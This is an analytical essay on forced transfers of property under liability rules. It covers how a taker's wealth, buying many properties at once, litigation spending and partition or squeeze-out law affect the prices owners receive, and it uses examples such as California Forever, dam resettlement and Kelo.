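A rich taker's willingness to pay can determine whether a taking counts as efficient. Suppose a house would add 0.1 to a person's utility, the award is $400,000, and the owner's reservation price is $500,000. If the person has $4 million, he would pay at most $381,000, so he leaves the house alone. If he has $5 million, he would pay up to $476,000, so he takes it, and the taking is inefficient by $24,000. If he has $6 million, he would pay up to $571,000, and the taking produces a surplus of $71,000. In both takings, the house adds the same utility and the owner is left $100,000 short, so the second is efficient only because the taker has more money.

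The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point in 1980 with an example that Liscow retells. Derek is poor and loves a certain book, but would sell it for $2 because he needs the money. Amartya is rich and mildly interested in the book, and would pay $3. Maximising willingness to pay means giving Derek's book to Amartya. Under the standard test, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, Amartya doesn't have to pay for it.

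Liscow asks how far this problem extends. If homeowners replace the laundromat in the pollution example, the result depends on their income. Suppose a rich homeowner would pay $10,000 for clean air and a poor one would pay $2,500, because she has more urgent things to buy. The scrubbers still cost $5,000. A court that compares the costs and benefits in these terms would hold the factory liable for polluting the rich homeowner. It would let the factory pollute the poor one without paying anything, even if they suffer equally. Liscow calls such a rule rich-biased. (He adds that courts typically give no compensation for this kind of harm to health when the victim loses no money, and that government regulation would be a more realistic setting.)

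He argues that rich-biased rules are far more common than the opposite, since rich people will pay more for most things. Poor people might pay more for a few goods, such as buses and public swimming pools. The US Department of Transportation values an hour saved on a flight more than an hour saved on most other journeys between cities, because air passengers have higher incomes. A careless driver can expect to owe more for injuring someone in a rich neighbourhood, because damages include the victim's lost wages. So under a liability rule, the official price of harming a person can be lower if she earns less, even if the taker's wealth stays the same.

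Liscow illustrates how much this can matter by imagining two towns that are identical except that each person's income is $9 in one and $1 in the other. He assumes that everyone has logarithmic utility and that a policymaker has ten units of clean air to distribute. By his calculation, the efficient policy gives all ten units to the rich town. A person who did not know which town she would live in would give up 45% of her income to have the air divided equally instead.

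Many economists accept that efficient rules can favour the rich but say this is no reason to change them. They think the law should make the total gain as large as possible, and governments should then use taxes and benefits to share it fairly. Liscow replies that this works only if someone actually makes the transfers. Economists more often say that governments should make them than that governments do make them. Voters may not notice a change in a legal rule, and the people who gain from it may organise to keep what they have.

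Liscow's evidence is thin and mixed. After American state courts ordered more school funding, which mostly benefited poor people, states did not offset the change through taxes or other spending, even decades later. But when courts ordered more spending on prisons, states seem to have cut programmes for people on low incomes to pay for it. Liscow does not claim to know which pattern is typical. He recommends keeping efficient rules where they are neutral or where governments make up the losses, and otherwise adopting rules that treat rich and poor people alike. Duncan Kennedy is less cautious and says that legislatures never adjust taxes to make up for changes in private law. Scholars separately dispute whether taxes would be a better tool if governments did use them.

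A simpler reply to Dworkin is that his example troubles us because the government takes Derek's book without paying for it. If Amartya would pay $3 and Derek would accept $2, they could trade and both be happier. A liability rule requires the taker to pay, so a rich person who takes under one is in a better moral position than Amartya. If the award is at least $2, Derek is no worse off by his own reckoning.

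That limits how far Liscow's argument applies to rich takers. His main complaint is that efficient policies give rich people things for free, which does not describe someone who pays a full award. The complaint does apply to any part of the owner's loss that the award doesn't cover, and to cases where a court decides that a harm to a poor person is too small, in money, to count at all.

### Takers who cannot pay and takers who always can

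Compensation can also fail to deter someone because he is poor. Suppose a builder is digging next to a $500,000 house that will collapse unless he spends $60,000 on supports. If he has $10 million and cares only about money, he buys the supports, because otherwise he will owe $500,000. If he has only $50,000, he can't afford the supports, and he would have little financial reason to borrow the money even if a bank offered it. He is judgment-proof, because a court can't collect more than $50,000 from him, however much it awards. Letting the house collapse is therefore cheaper for him than preventing it.

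Now suppose the builder has $1 trillion and is digging a swimming pool for himself. Putting in the supports would delay the pool until after the summer. If he would rather pay $500,000 than wait, the house collapses here too. A larger award might again make no difference unless it were enormous.

The neighbour is much better off with the second builder because he pays her. If $500,000 is her true reservation price, compensation fails in his case only if we think that no price the law sets for him should let him destroy her home.

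The two problems can occur together. Shareholders usually risk only what they put into a company, so a rich person can run a dangerous business through a company with few assets. He may then keep the profits from good years while the company remains too poor to pay for a disaster.

A law can deal with judgment-proof takers by requiring them to pay before they take, so that a taker who can't raise the award doesn't get the property. This works for deliberate takings such as eminent domain, but not for accidents, because they aren't planned. The requirement also won't stop a very rich taker, who is sure to have the money.

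Compensation also fails to deter people who expect to avoid paying it, which is partly why criminal law penalizes a thief by more than the goods are worth. Nozick lists what such a person risks if he is caught: the compensation, the expense of the investigation and trial, and the psychological and social burden of going through them.

Compensation and expenses soon become trivial to a very rich person, but the shame of standing trial may hurt him as much as it would hurt anyone else. A liability rule removes the penalty most likely to deter him, because it lets him take property lawfully and so avoid a criminal trial. Public anger may cause a little of the same shame, as when the Browns told a national broadcaster that the sale of their home was theft, but a taker who doesn't mind being unpopular can ignore it.

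## What happens to the price when one rich taker takes many things?

A taker rich enough to take a thousand houses changes the price of other houses in the market, while someone who takes only one does not. An award based on the price before the taking does not reflect that change, which helps a profit-seeking company as much as a billionaire who wants the houses for himself.

### The thousandth house costs as much as the first

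Suppose a town has 1,000 similar houses, and their owners' reservation prices are spread evenly from $300,000 to $700,000. Houses sell for about $300,000 because the few for sale belong to the people who least mind leaving. The other owners still live in their homes because they value them at more than the market price.

Now suppose one taker wants every house in the town. If a court sets the award at the market price of $300,000 a house, the taker pays $300 million. The houses are worth $500 million to their owners, who together lose $200 million. A buyer who had no power to take the houses, and had to offer every owner the same price, would need to offer $700,000 a house to get the last owner to agree. The owners would then receive $700 million, which is $200 million more than the houses are worth to them.

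| Houses | Price that enough owners accept | Cost of buying | Cost of taking | Saving from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $340,000 | $34 million | $30 million | $4 million |
| 500 | $500,000 | $250 million | $150 million | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $700,000 | $700 million | $300 million | $400 million |

The buyer must raise the price by $400 to get each additional house, and must pay that increase on all the other houses too. The thousandth house therefore adds about $1.1 million to the buyer's bill, but only $300,000 to the taker's, the same as the first house.

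Taking ten times as many houses saves a hundred times as much money. The power to take is therefore worth far more to someone who can afford the whole town than to someone who can afford a few houses. So wealth matters even when the taker is a firm, although being rich doesn't make a firm pay more for any single property.

The rising price also limits how many houses a buyer wants. Suppose each house is worth $400,000 to the buyer, however many he gets. Only 250 owners value their homes at less than that, so in an efficient outcome he would get 250 houses.

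| | Houses transferred | Gain to buyer or taker | Gain to owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 250 | Depends on price | Depends on price | $12.5 million |
| Voluntary purchase at one price | 125 | $6.3 million | $3.1 million | $9.4 million |
| Taking at $300,000 | 1,000 | $100 million | −$200 million | −$100 million |

The voluntary buyer stops at 125 houses because buying more would raise the price of the others. Economists call such a buyer a monopsonist. He buys too few houses, so the voluntary market is also inefficient, but the lost gain is about $3 million, while the taking destroys $100 million.

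The result depends heavily on the award. If the court awarded $500,000, the average value to the owners, this taker would take nothing, although 250 transfers would have been worthwhile. The award may also catch up with the market price if the taker takes things in stages and the court looks at recent sales each time. A taker with enough money to take everything at once avoids paying these higher awards.

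### Fifty thousand acres in Solano County

California Forever, a company backed by Silicon Valley investors, wants to build a city of about 400,000 people on farmland east of San Francisco. The company had no power to take the land, so it had to buy it. Its investors funded the secret purchase of around 50,000 acres for $900 million, according to SFist's *California Forever Team Adds Two Former Newsom Aides In Clear Political Ploy* (2026). If both round numbers are right, the average price was $18,000 an acre.

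Flannery Associates, a subsidiary of California Forever, estimated in its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023) that land in the area was worth between $1,500 and $4,000 an acre before it began buying. The complaint opened a lawsuit against landowners who had not sold on the company's terms, so it is one side's account, but it is unusually detailed about prices. In 2017 the company agreed to pay around $4,500 an acre for several properties that were already on the market. In November 2018 it wrote to most landowners in the area, including people who had no plans to sell, and offered many of them $8,500 an acre. It later raised its offers to more than $15,000. Many sellers could also keep their income from wind turbines for decades, or stay on the land rent-free.

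The complaint's account of one group of family companies, which owned about 3,190 acres, shows how far offers and appraisals can drift apart.

| Date | Company's offer per acre | Appraised value per acre |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | $4,800 (for part of the land) | |
| Late 2018 | $8,500 | |
| February 2020 | $11,300 | |
| June and August 2021 | $12,250 | $4,000 (for part of the land) |
| April 2023 | | About $5,100 |

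The owners refused every offer, including one of $39 million. An award at the 2023 appraisal would have given them $16.3 million for the same land. Both appraisals may be low, because the family used the first when giving away shares in the companies, and the buyer obtained the second a month before it sued. But they suggest that an official valuation need not rise much even after years of buying at two or three times the old price.

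At the top of California Forever's own range of market values, compensation for all 50,000 acres would have been $200 million. The company paid more than four times that, so with a power to take the land, it could have kept most of the money. It says on its website that it bought from about 600 landowners and made them multimillionaires.

The price rose partly because the company was working its way up to more reluctant owners, and partly because owners could see that a determined buyer with a lot of money had arrived. In October 2018, one family agreed to sell 279 acres for $5,700 an acre. A few weeks later, the family was offered $8,500 an acre for other land and eventually declined. Flannery blamed a conspiracy. It attached to its complaint a July 2022 text message in which one landowner wrote that the remaining owners should agree on what they would want for their properties, so that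 the company's attorney could not "play owners against owners". The company said the conspiracy had made it overpay by at least $170 million. Antitrust law triples such damages, so the company claimed at least $510 million.

The owners' lawyers, by contrast, said that the land had not been for sale and that the owners did not want to sell it, Courthouse News reported from a hearing. Ian Anderson, a farmer whose family was among those sued, said "It's not just about the money" in KQED's *California Forever lawsuit looms as Solano County farmers fight back*. He found growing crops and raising livestock more meaningful than cashing in and starting again elsewhere. According to the complaint, however, Anderson told his broker in May 2022 that $12,000 an acre was fine, and two months later his lawyers asked for $32,000 and a long list of other benefits. As with Taney's parcel at Guidacres, an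 outsider can't easily tell whether he was very attached to the farm or was a holdout.

No court decided the question. Shearman's *Eastern District Of California Denies Motion* explains that the judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2024 because he found that the messages made an agreement on price plausible, which is all a complaint has to show at that stage. KQED's *Farmers Who Refused to Sell Land to California Forever Settle Suits* reports that most of the defendants, including the Andersons, later settled. The last two had settled by January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *California Forever developer settles price-fixing lawsuit with final defendants* (2026).

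The case also bears on the Guidacres argument for a power to take, because California Forever assembled an area larger than many cities without one. The company could leave gaps, swap parcels and keep raising its offers, and for several years few people knew what it was planning. A power line or a railway needs an unbroken strip of land, so its builder has less freedom to work around owners who refuse. But where a project can tolerate some refusals, a very rich buyer needs a power to take less than a town with a small budget does, because it can afford to pay owners what they ask.

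### When everyone needs a replacement at once

An award at market value should, in principle, let an owner buy something similar. This works if one family loses its home and hundreds of others are for sale, but less well if a thousand families lose their homes in the same month and all look for new ones nearby.

Suppose those thousand families find only 600 houses for sale. Then 400 of them will not get one, at least for a while, however large the award. If the court adds $100,000 to every award, all the families can bid $100,000 more for the same 600 houses. The extra money helps only if it leads more owners to sell or builders to build. Builders can usually add houses within a few years, but the amount of farmland in a valley can't grow much.

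Large dams provide the best evidence, because a reservoir can flood the farms of tens of thousands of people at once. The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement* (2000) reviews eight dam projects in six countries, each of which displaced between about 5,000 and 240,000 people. The Bank's evaluators warn that when many displaced people take unrestricted cash and compete for a limited pool of land, prices "spiral beyond all reasonable budget limits". Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, reports that land prices near relocation sites can double or triple almost overnight. Slides in the World Bank's archives also list inflation from a shortage of materials, along with rising land prices, among the problems with compensation.

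The evaluators' main example is the Pak Mun dam in Thailand. The first compensation rates for land proved too low because prices rose as the reservoir filled. The power company eventually multiplied the rate by five, to $8,750 a hectare, but the evaluators say each increase only pushed land prices higher.

But Pak Mun is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to the same evaluation, families spent less than 6% of their compensation on land, because farming no longer paid well. They used the money to change occupations and buy things for their households. If so few of them wanted another farm, the rising price of farms cannot have hurt most of them much. It is also somewhat unclear how such a small share of the money could have pushed up land prices, unless very little land was for sale.

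The evaluators say cash was also a significant help to the poorest people displaced by the Nangbeto dam in Togo, and they recommend offering it as one option among several. When the Bank's evaluators made a similar recommendation in 1998, Peter Bosshard of the Berne Declaration, a Swiss group, called it "outright dangerous" (Bretton Woods Project, *New criticisms of the Bank's resettlement record*, 1998). Until then, the Bank's policy had been to replace land with land, at least on paper.

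The Bank often failed to carry out that policy. *Early Experience with Involuntary Resettlement* (1993), a report by the World Bank's evaluators, covers four projects in Ghana, India and Thailand. An irrigation project in the Indian state of Karnataka was supposed to provide farmland but gave people none. Landowners became landless, and most affected households lost income. People who had never owned land also suffered, because there were fewer farms to employ them. Such people usually get no compensation under a liability rule, since they have no entitlement to the land. In neighbouring Maharashtra, a similar project gave about half the affected families irrigated land, and incomes rose.

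But replacing land with land can be very expensive. After the Itaparica dam displaced 49,500 people in Brazil, many demanded irrigated plots near the reservoir. The soil was sandy, and the evaluators estimated that the plots would eventually cost almost $200,000 per household. Families that took cash and left received about $5,000. Those on the plots still depended on free water and income support. The projects that worked best, in China, relied heavily on finding people other kinds of work. At one of them, Shuikou, incomes recovered within about two years of the last move and rose a further 44% by 1996, helped by an economic boom on the nearby coast.

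Fujikura and Nakayama (2013) compared the two kinds of compensation more directly, using household surveys from ten dam resettlements in Indonesia, Japan, Laos, Sri Lanka and Turkey. Six had paid cash and four had provided land, and nearly all had been completed at least twenty years earlier. They found no significant difference in how well the two worked, though cash had a small advantage for farmers who wanted to change occupation. The study counts against any general claim that cash fails, but ten programmes in five very different countries are too few to rule out a difference, and a temporary jump in land prices would have faded after twenty years.

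Cash seems to work for people who are content to buy something different, such as a shop or a flat in town, but it fails those who want to keep farming near their old home when thousands of others want the same. The takers in all these cases were public agencies, often short of money, so the harm came from the scale of the taking rather than the taker's wealth. A private party would need enormous wealth to cause the same harm, but one with that wealth and a right to take could easily displace more people than the local market can rehouse.

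### Who can afford to argue about the award

The discussion so far has treated the award as a fixed number, but in practice the two sides fight over it. In Grant County, the appraisers for the utility and for one of the homeowners were nearly $600,000 apart. In Karnataka, many people displaced by dams had to sue for higher compensation until the authorities raised their rates and introduced awards by consent. Lawyers and expert witnesses cost money, so the side that can spend more may get a better price.

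A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the owner and the taker disagree over $100,000, and each side gets a share of that amount equal to its share of the total spending. If the owner spends x and the taker spends y, the owner expects to gain

100,000 × x / (x + y) − x

and the taker faces the same problem with x and y swapped. If both can spend as much as they like, each does best by spending $25,000. The owner expects to receive half of the disputed amount, or $50,000, and keeps $25,000 after paying her lawyers.

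If she can afford only $5,000, the taker's best reply is to spend √(100,000 × 5,000) − 5,000, or $17,361. Her share falls to 5,000 / 22,361, or about 22%. The dispute costs the taker $39,721, including its legal bill and what it pays her, compared with $75,000 against an owner who could match its spending.

Once the taker has $25,000 to spend, further wealth makes no difference in this model. A trillionaire would also spend $17,361 against the poorer owner, because more lawyers would cost him more than they saved. The owner does badly because she lacks money, and she would do equally badly against a modest local company.

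A large taker benefits from having many similar cases. Lawyers call such a party a *repeat player*, while an owner will probably go through this only once. The taker already knows the appraisers and judges, and can reuse the same experts. It can also settle the cases it expects to lose and take the promising ones to trial, where they may produce a ruling that helps it later.

Suppose the first ruling will decide how the court values ten similar houses. The taker then has $1 million at stake, while the owner still has $100,000. If both can spend freely, the taker spends about $82,600 and the owner about $8,300. Her expected share is about 9%, which leaves her a gain of roughly $800 after costs, so she might as well accept the first offer. Giving her more money would not help, since she is already spending as much as is worthwhile. She could do better by joining the other nine owners, because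 together they would have as much at stake as the taker and could again expect half.

The model probably exaggerates the effect of spending. A second expert report adds less than the first, and a jury may distrust the side with more lawyers. If judges find the right value regardless of who pays for the argument, the owner's share does not depend on her budget. The model also assumes that each side pays its own legal costs.

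A taker can also use its money outside the valuation dispute. According to Flannery's complaint, one family sold the company its interests in several properties as part of settling an earlier lawsuit. In the antitrust case, the company argued that each defendant was liable for the full damages of at least $510 million. Lawyers for the landowners accused it of using "strong-armed" tactics to force farmers to sell (Insurance Journal, 2024). California Forever replies that the defendants were themselves wealthy, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it settled on generous terms. The owners had property-rule protection throughout, and many could pay for good lawyers, but people with less money might have sold much sooner.

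Wealth can also influence the public bodies that make the decisions. After California Forever withdrew a 2024 ballot measure to rezone its land, it proposed that nearby Suisun City annex the land, which would avoid a countywide vote. CBS News' *Suisun City, California Forever announce deal for first phase of downtown property* reports that the company is also buying buildings in the city's centre for $1.5 million, which its chief executive says helps with the city's budget shortfall. Los Angeles Times' *California Forever tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers* (2026) reports that it has hired two former leaders of the state senate to seek a law that would, among other things, limit legal challenges to 270 days. This is lawful, and the company's opponents have organised too, petitioning to remove members of the city council. These decisions concern permission to build rather than the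 price of land, but a rich taker could lobby the same way over how the law calculates awards.

### Bargaining with a taker who can go ahead anyway

Most forced sales end in an agreement, so the award matters mainly as what each side expects if talks fail. Suppose both sides expect an award of $300,000, and a trial would cost the owner $50,000 and the taker $20,000. The owner should accept any offer above $250,000, and the taker should pay anything below $320,000, so they will settle between those two figures. That range stays the same even if the owner would never have sold voluntarily for less than $500,000 and the taker would have paid $5 million.

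Engert and Hofmann, in *Ask, don't just take*, work out how the threat of taking changes what a taker offers. In their main model, only the owner knows what the property is worth to him, and the taker makes a single offer. If he refuses and she takes the property under a liability rule, each side must pay the costs of the conflict. They also assume, generously, that a court then discovers the property's true value to him and awards exactly that.

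Suppose the property could be worth anything from nothing to $1 million to its owner, with every value equally likely. Litigation after a taking costs each side $100,000. Without a sale or a taking, each side still spends $50,000 settling where the owner's rights end. Under Engert and Hofmann's formulas, a taker who values the property at $680,000 offers $340,000, half its value to her. If the owner refuses, she gives up, because damages and legal costs would probably exceed her gain. A taker who values it at $700,000 offers only $100,000. She plans to take the property if the owner refuses, so she needs to tempt only owners who would do badly in court. An owner who values the property at $200,000 accepts, because a $200,000 award would leave him only $100,000 after legal costs.

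Under a property rule, the second taker would have offered $350,000. The liability rule therefore barely changes what moderately interested takers offer, but it makes eager takers offer much less. Litigation costs protect owners from a taker with little to gain, who would rather walk away than pay to go to court. When the taker has a lot to gain, those costs hurt owners, because they will accept a low offer to avoid litigation.

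Engert and Hofmann do not include the taker's wealth in their model, but a person who wants a house for himself will usually pay more for it as he gets richer. In the model, if his willingness to pay rises from $680,000 to $700,000, he cuts his offer by $240,000. Buyers in an ordinary market tend to offer more as they get richer, but a buyer with a power to take may no longer need the owner's agreement once he is rich enough.

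Litigation costs are often large enough for this to matter. Engert and Hofmann cite a study of injury claims against Texan firms in which handling the claims cost 75 cents for every dollar the victims received. They also cite expert estimates that put the legal costs of a complicated €5 million contract dispute at 52% of the claim in England, 13% in Japan and 4% in Germany. An owner's position when a taker threatens to go to court may therefore depend a good deal on the country she lives in.

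They conclude that property rules are usually more efficient, which supports the traditional advice to use them where people can bargain. In their main model, the exception is when litigation is very cheap and the taker values the property highly. Under a property rule, a buyer offers only half of what the property is worth to her, so owners refuse many sales that would have benefited both sides. A cheap lawsuit would correct this. If the owner makes the offer instead, a property rule is always at least as good as a liability rule.

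Other economists view liability rules more favourably because they assume that the award is fixed in advance. Ayres and Talley (1995), whose argument Engert and Hofmann summarise, note that an owner who values her property above a fixed award has a reason to say so, because she can offer the taker money to leave it alone. Eminent domain, which pays market value, comes closer to this assumption. But if a very rich person would pay $5 million for a house and the award is $300,000, the owner would need to pay the taker $4.7 million to keep it.

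## Who gains and who loses where private parties can already take and pay?

Few people may take a stranger's house by paying for it, but the law gives some private parties similar but narrower powers. A co-owner can force the sale of family land, a majority shareholder can buy out the minority, and a pipeline company can take a strip of a farm. Cities sometimes take land for private developers, and some governments are considering whether to let AI companies use books without permission. Most of these takers have ordinary wealth, so the evidence is mainly about owners who have very little money.

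### A small share in the family land

When a landowner dies without a will, the heirs usually become *tenants in common*, each owning a fraction of the whole property. After a few generations, dozens of cousins may share one farm. Any of them can ask a court to end the shared ownership, a procedure called *partition*. Chang and Fennell report in *Partition and Revelation* that every jurisdiction they know of lets a single co-owner do this. Without this right, a cousin who wanted to leave would need everyone's agreement, and any of the others could hold out.

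The right to force a sale comes with the share, so a stranger who bought a share last month also has it. *Forced Sale Risk* (Mitchell, Malpezzi and Green, 2010) describes speculators who buy small shares to force a sale of the whole property and then buy it cheaply.

A court can divide the land physically, which lawyers call partition in kind, or sell it and divide the money. Most American states officially prefer division. To get a sale, a co-owner must usually show that division would be impractical or would seriously harm the owners, and many courts decide this by asking whether the pieces would be worth much less than the whole. A New York court ordered the sale of commercial property in Brooklyn that the owner opposing the sale had valued at $77 million whole and $75.8 million in pieces. A North Carolina court refused to order a sale where division would have cost the owners $2,100 on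 land worth $280,000. Mitchell and colleagues object that courts making this comparison assume the whole property will sell for its market value, which seldom happens in a forced sale.

The highest bidder at a public auction sets the price in a partition sale, not an official, so the sale isn't a liability rule in the strict sense. The sheriff can often hold the auction within thirty days of the first notice, which may describe the land only by its legal coordinates. In nearly all states, the winner must pay cash immediately. Courts have upheld winning bids of half the appraised value or less. In one Delaware case, two co-owners who hoped to buy the family farm at a discount asked the court to stop the sale because the other owners had advertised it too widely.

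Suppose a speculator pays $10,000 for a 5% share in land worth $200,000, forces an auction and wins it with a bid of $100,000. He gets 5% of his bid back, so he spends $105,000 in total. The heirs, who own the other 95%, receive $95,000 for shares worth $190,000. They could have outbid him only if they had the cash on the day, since a bank takes weeks to approve a mortgage.

The speculator needs more ready cash than the family has, and that may not be much. Wealthier co-owners can avoid the problem because their lawyers have them sign agreements that limit or waive the right to partition. A family that inherited its land without a will probably has no such agreement.

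Some economists defend partition sales by arguing that they keep land in one piece of an efficient size. Others add that a sale sends the land to whoever values it most, since relatives attached to it can bid. The weakness in the second argument is that a poor family's bid reflects how much money it has as well as its attachment to the land. Liscow found the same weakness in efficiency tests generally.

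It is unclear how much families lose, because research on partition prices is "practically nonexistent", according to Mitchell and colleagues. The best-known evidence is reporting by the Associated Press, which found many cases in the South in which speculators bought small shares in land that Black families had owned for generations and persuaded courts to order its sale. Mitchell and colleagues know of no similar evidence that speculators have systematically targeted white families. A 1984 study estimated that heirs held 41% of Black-owned land in the southeastern states as tenants in common, but there is no comparable figure for white-owned land.

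Foreclosures are a rough comparison. *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011) found that foreclosed homes sold for about 27% less on average, and that the discount was larger for cheap houses in cheap neighbourhoods. But the researchers suspect that vandalism explains some of the discount, and a farm that a family still lives on is unlikely to have been vandalised.

Mitchell and colleagues also ask, as a question for research, whether Black owners face a "double discount", losing a further amount because of their race. Drukker and Ma (2024), in *Racial disparities in home selling*, found that Black sellers earned 0.36% a year less on comparable homes sold between 2003 and 2020, but that the gap almost disappeared once they controlled for listing price and time on the market. The difference therefore seems to come from how people market their homes. The study covers home sales in general, so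 it doesn't show whether Black owners lose more at courthouse auctions.

The Uniform Law Commission, a body that drafts model laws for American states, approved the *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* in 2010 to address these sales. A bill to adopt it in Washington, D.C., the Council of the District of Columbia's *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2021), sets out the main steps:

1. The co-owner who wants partition must notify the others.
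2. A court-ordered appraisal determines the market value.
3. The other co-owners get a right of first refusal.
4. If none of them buys, the court divides the land unless this would greatly harm the co-owners as a group.
5. If the court orders a sale instead, the land goes on the open market for a reasonable time at no less than the court's value.

In the example above, the family could now buy the speculator's share for $10,000, the price he paid. He becomes the one who must sell at an official price, and his plan no longer makes money. However, a richer speculator might buy two thirds of the shares before going to court. The family would then need $133,000 to buy him out, and would have to rely on the court to divide the land.

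A case in Texas, which has adopted the Act, involved shares of this size. West (2025) reports that Joseph Atkinson left 152 acres to his three daughters. Paula Atkinson kept her share, but the other two sold theirs to outside buyers, who sued for partition. The appeal court held that a judge must divide the land unless the party opposing division proves that it would substantially harm all the co-owners. Buying two thirds of the property did not entitle the buyers to the rest.

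States have adopted the Act gradually, but Mitchell, in *Historic Partition Law Reform*, considers even this a remarkable success because partition law had changed little since the 1800s. New Jersey's version took effect in 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the Oregon Law Commission has drafted one for 2027. Campaigns to pass it elsewhere were continuing in August 2026, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *Don't Lose the Farm*. Where the old rules still apply, owning a small share can be enough to force the auction of a whole farm.

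### Shareholders who have to sell

Company law gives majority owners a similar power over the minority. Suppose an investor owns 85% of a company and wants the rest. She can create a new company and merge the two on terms that give the remaining shareholders cash for their shares. This is a *squeeze-out merger*. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, she usually needs a board decision and a shareholder vote, which she can win with her own shares. If she owns 90%, she doesn't need the vote.

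The controlling shareholder proposes the price. A shareholder who thinks it is too low can reject the money and ask a court to appraise the shares at "fair value". Under Delaware law, fair value excludes any value the merger creates. If shares are worth $20 in the existing company but $30 to an owner who can combine it with another business, the court aims to award $20. The taker then keeps the whole surplus, as in the earlier example where the award equaled the reservation price.

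The usual justification for forcing shareholders to sell is the holdout problem, since a veto would let someone with ten shares block the purchase of a whole company. Money also replaces a share far better than a home, because most shareholders want only the income or the resale value. An accurate award therefore leaves them with little to complain about.

Accurate valuation is hard, though. A company controlled by the financier Ronald Perelman bought most of the shares in Technicolor, the film-processing company, and in 1983 squeezed out the remaining shareholders at $23 a share. One of them, Cinerama, refused the price and asked for an appraisal. At the first trial, Technicolor's expert valued the shares at $13.14 and Cinerama's at $62.75. Twenty years after the squeeze-out, in a passage that Mitchell and colleagues quote, the judge wrote that valuation decisions are "impossible to make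 with anything approaching complete confidence". The Delaware Supreme Court settled on $28.41 in 2005.

Cinerama owned about 200,000 shares, so it won roughly $1.1 million more than the merger price, plus interest. Someone with 100 shares would have won $541. Appraisal therefore protects large investors much better than small ones, unless the small ones can join a case that someone else pays for.

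Courts can also award too much. In a Minnesota case about a small company, a lower court valued one shareholder's third at $475,381 and ordered a buyout. The state's supreme court found that the payment would take unfairly from the remaining owners and probably strip the company of cash it needed to grow. The takers in that case were less able to pay than Perelman.

These two cases illustrate how the procedure works, but they are too few to show how minority shareholders usually fare. The taker's wealth matters mainly at the beginning, because buying control of a large company takes a lot of money. After that, the majority shareholder's votes give her the power to squeeze out the others, and more wealth would not add to that power.

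### Pipelines and power lines

To build an interstate gas pipeline in the United States, a company must first persuade a federal regulator that the public needs it. If the regulator issues a certificate, the company may *condemn* land along the route (take it by eminent domain) when it can't agree on terms with the owner. A court then sets the compensation. Power lines fall mostly under state law, as in the Georgia and Washington disputes described earlier.

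Maryland has had a similar dispute over the Piedmont line, a proposed power line about 67 miles long. It would help supply a grid where demand is growing, partly because of data centres in northern Virginia. In 2025 many landowners refused to let the developer, PSEG, survey their property. PSEG sued them, and a federal judge ordered owners to allow the surveys, although the state had not yet decided whether to approve the line.

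A very rich technology company can benefit from such a taking without being the taker. Its wealth creates the demand that makes a new line worth building.

Condemnation for someone else's benefit is a long-standing practice. Guan's *Property Rights and Involuntary Contracting* describes a Kansas railroad that wanted to add tracks in the 1920s. The tracks would cut off a chemical manufacturer's road and the underground pipes that carried its products to nearby soap factories. Only one neighbour's land offered a practical new route, so he could have demanded a huge price for it. The railroad instead condemned a wider strip of his land than its tracks needed, and gave the manufacturer a new road and right of way. This kept the soap factories supplied but took away the neighbour's chance to bargain.

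People have objected most strongly to pipelines for carbon dioxide. Summit Carbon Solutions wants to collect the gas from ethanol plants across five midwestern states and bury it in North Dakota. Federal law gives such pipelines no general power of condemnation, so the company depends on each state's law. To condemn land in South Dakota, Summit had to be a "common carrier", a business that transports goods for the public. The state's supreme court ruled in 2024 that Summit had not yet shown that it was one, and in March 2025 the state banned eminent domain for carbon pipelines. Iowa's legislature also passed restrictions that year, but the governor vetoed them.

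The South Dakota ban restores landowners' property-rule protection, so a few holdouts might now stop a pipeline that most owners along the route would accept. This is a serious loss if the pipeline is worth building, but the landowners and the company disagree about that.

Nearly all the research on what owners receive for condemned land concerns takings by public agencies. Mitchell and colleagues review several studies, and the results vary.

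| Place and period | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Nassau County, New York, early 1960s | 84% of owners who settled got less than the county's lowest appraisal. 85% of those who went to trial got at least that much |
| Chicago, 1962–1970 | Owners of expensive properties got more than market value, and owners of cheap ones got less |
| California, 1985–1999 | Juries awarded 41% more on average than the government's final offer |
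| Las Vegas airport | Appraisers valued 60 homes 17% too high overall, but valued the cheaper ones too low |
| New York City, 1990–2002 | 53% of 89 owners who settled got less than market value, 40% got more and 7% got about the right amount |

Another California study found that owners got almost 5% more than comparable sellers in the open market, perhaps because the state wanted to avoid lawsuits. But in both studies that compared cheap and expensive property, the owners of cheap property did worse.

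Owners with strong cases are more likely to go to court, so we can't assume from the trial figures that those who settled would have won as much. In Nassau County, however, negotiators could agree to no more than 60% to 85% of the appraised value. They usually didn't show owners the county's appraisal, and most owners who settled had no lawyer. This fits the earlier argument that repeat players have advantages.

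These studies suggest that an owner's wealth affects the price, but none of them compares rich takers with poor ones. They therefore don't show whether Georgia Power would pay less if it were twice as large.

### Taking homes for a developer

In *Kelo*, the taker was a city, but much of the land was meant for private businesses. New London, Connecticut, had lost a naval research centre, and its unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. In 1998 the drug company Pfizer announced it would build a research facility next to the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood. A non-profit corporation working for the city planned a hotel, shops, offices and new homes nearby. It bought most of the land by agreement and condemned the rest.

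Nine owners with fifteen properties refused to sell. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had been born in her house in 1918 and lived there all her life. The city had to show only that the taking served a public purpose, and it did not claim that the houses were in bad condition. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that economic development qualified as a public purpose. The owners could still dispute the compensation in court.

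Calabresi recalls that the decision made many people furious and that some demonstrated at the home of Justice Souter, who had joined the majority. In her dissent, Justice O'Connor predicted that the beneficiaries would be people with "disproportionate influence and power in the political process", including large corporations and developers.

The homes were cleared, but the planned development was never built. In 2009 Pfizer announced that it would leave New London, and the condemned land remained largely empty for more than a decade. Susette Kelo's pink house survived only because a supporter had it taken apart and rebuilt elsewhere in the city.

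This outcome counts against the city's forecast, but it doesn't prove that all such projects fail. A successful development might have brought jobs to people poorer than the homeowners, and a few owners might have stopped it by refusing to sell. But the city didn't have to guarantee any of those jobs, and an owner whose home is taken for a promised hotel loses the home even if no one builds the hotel.

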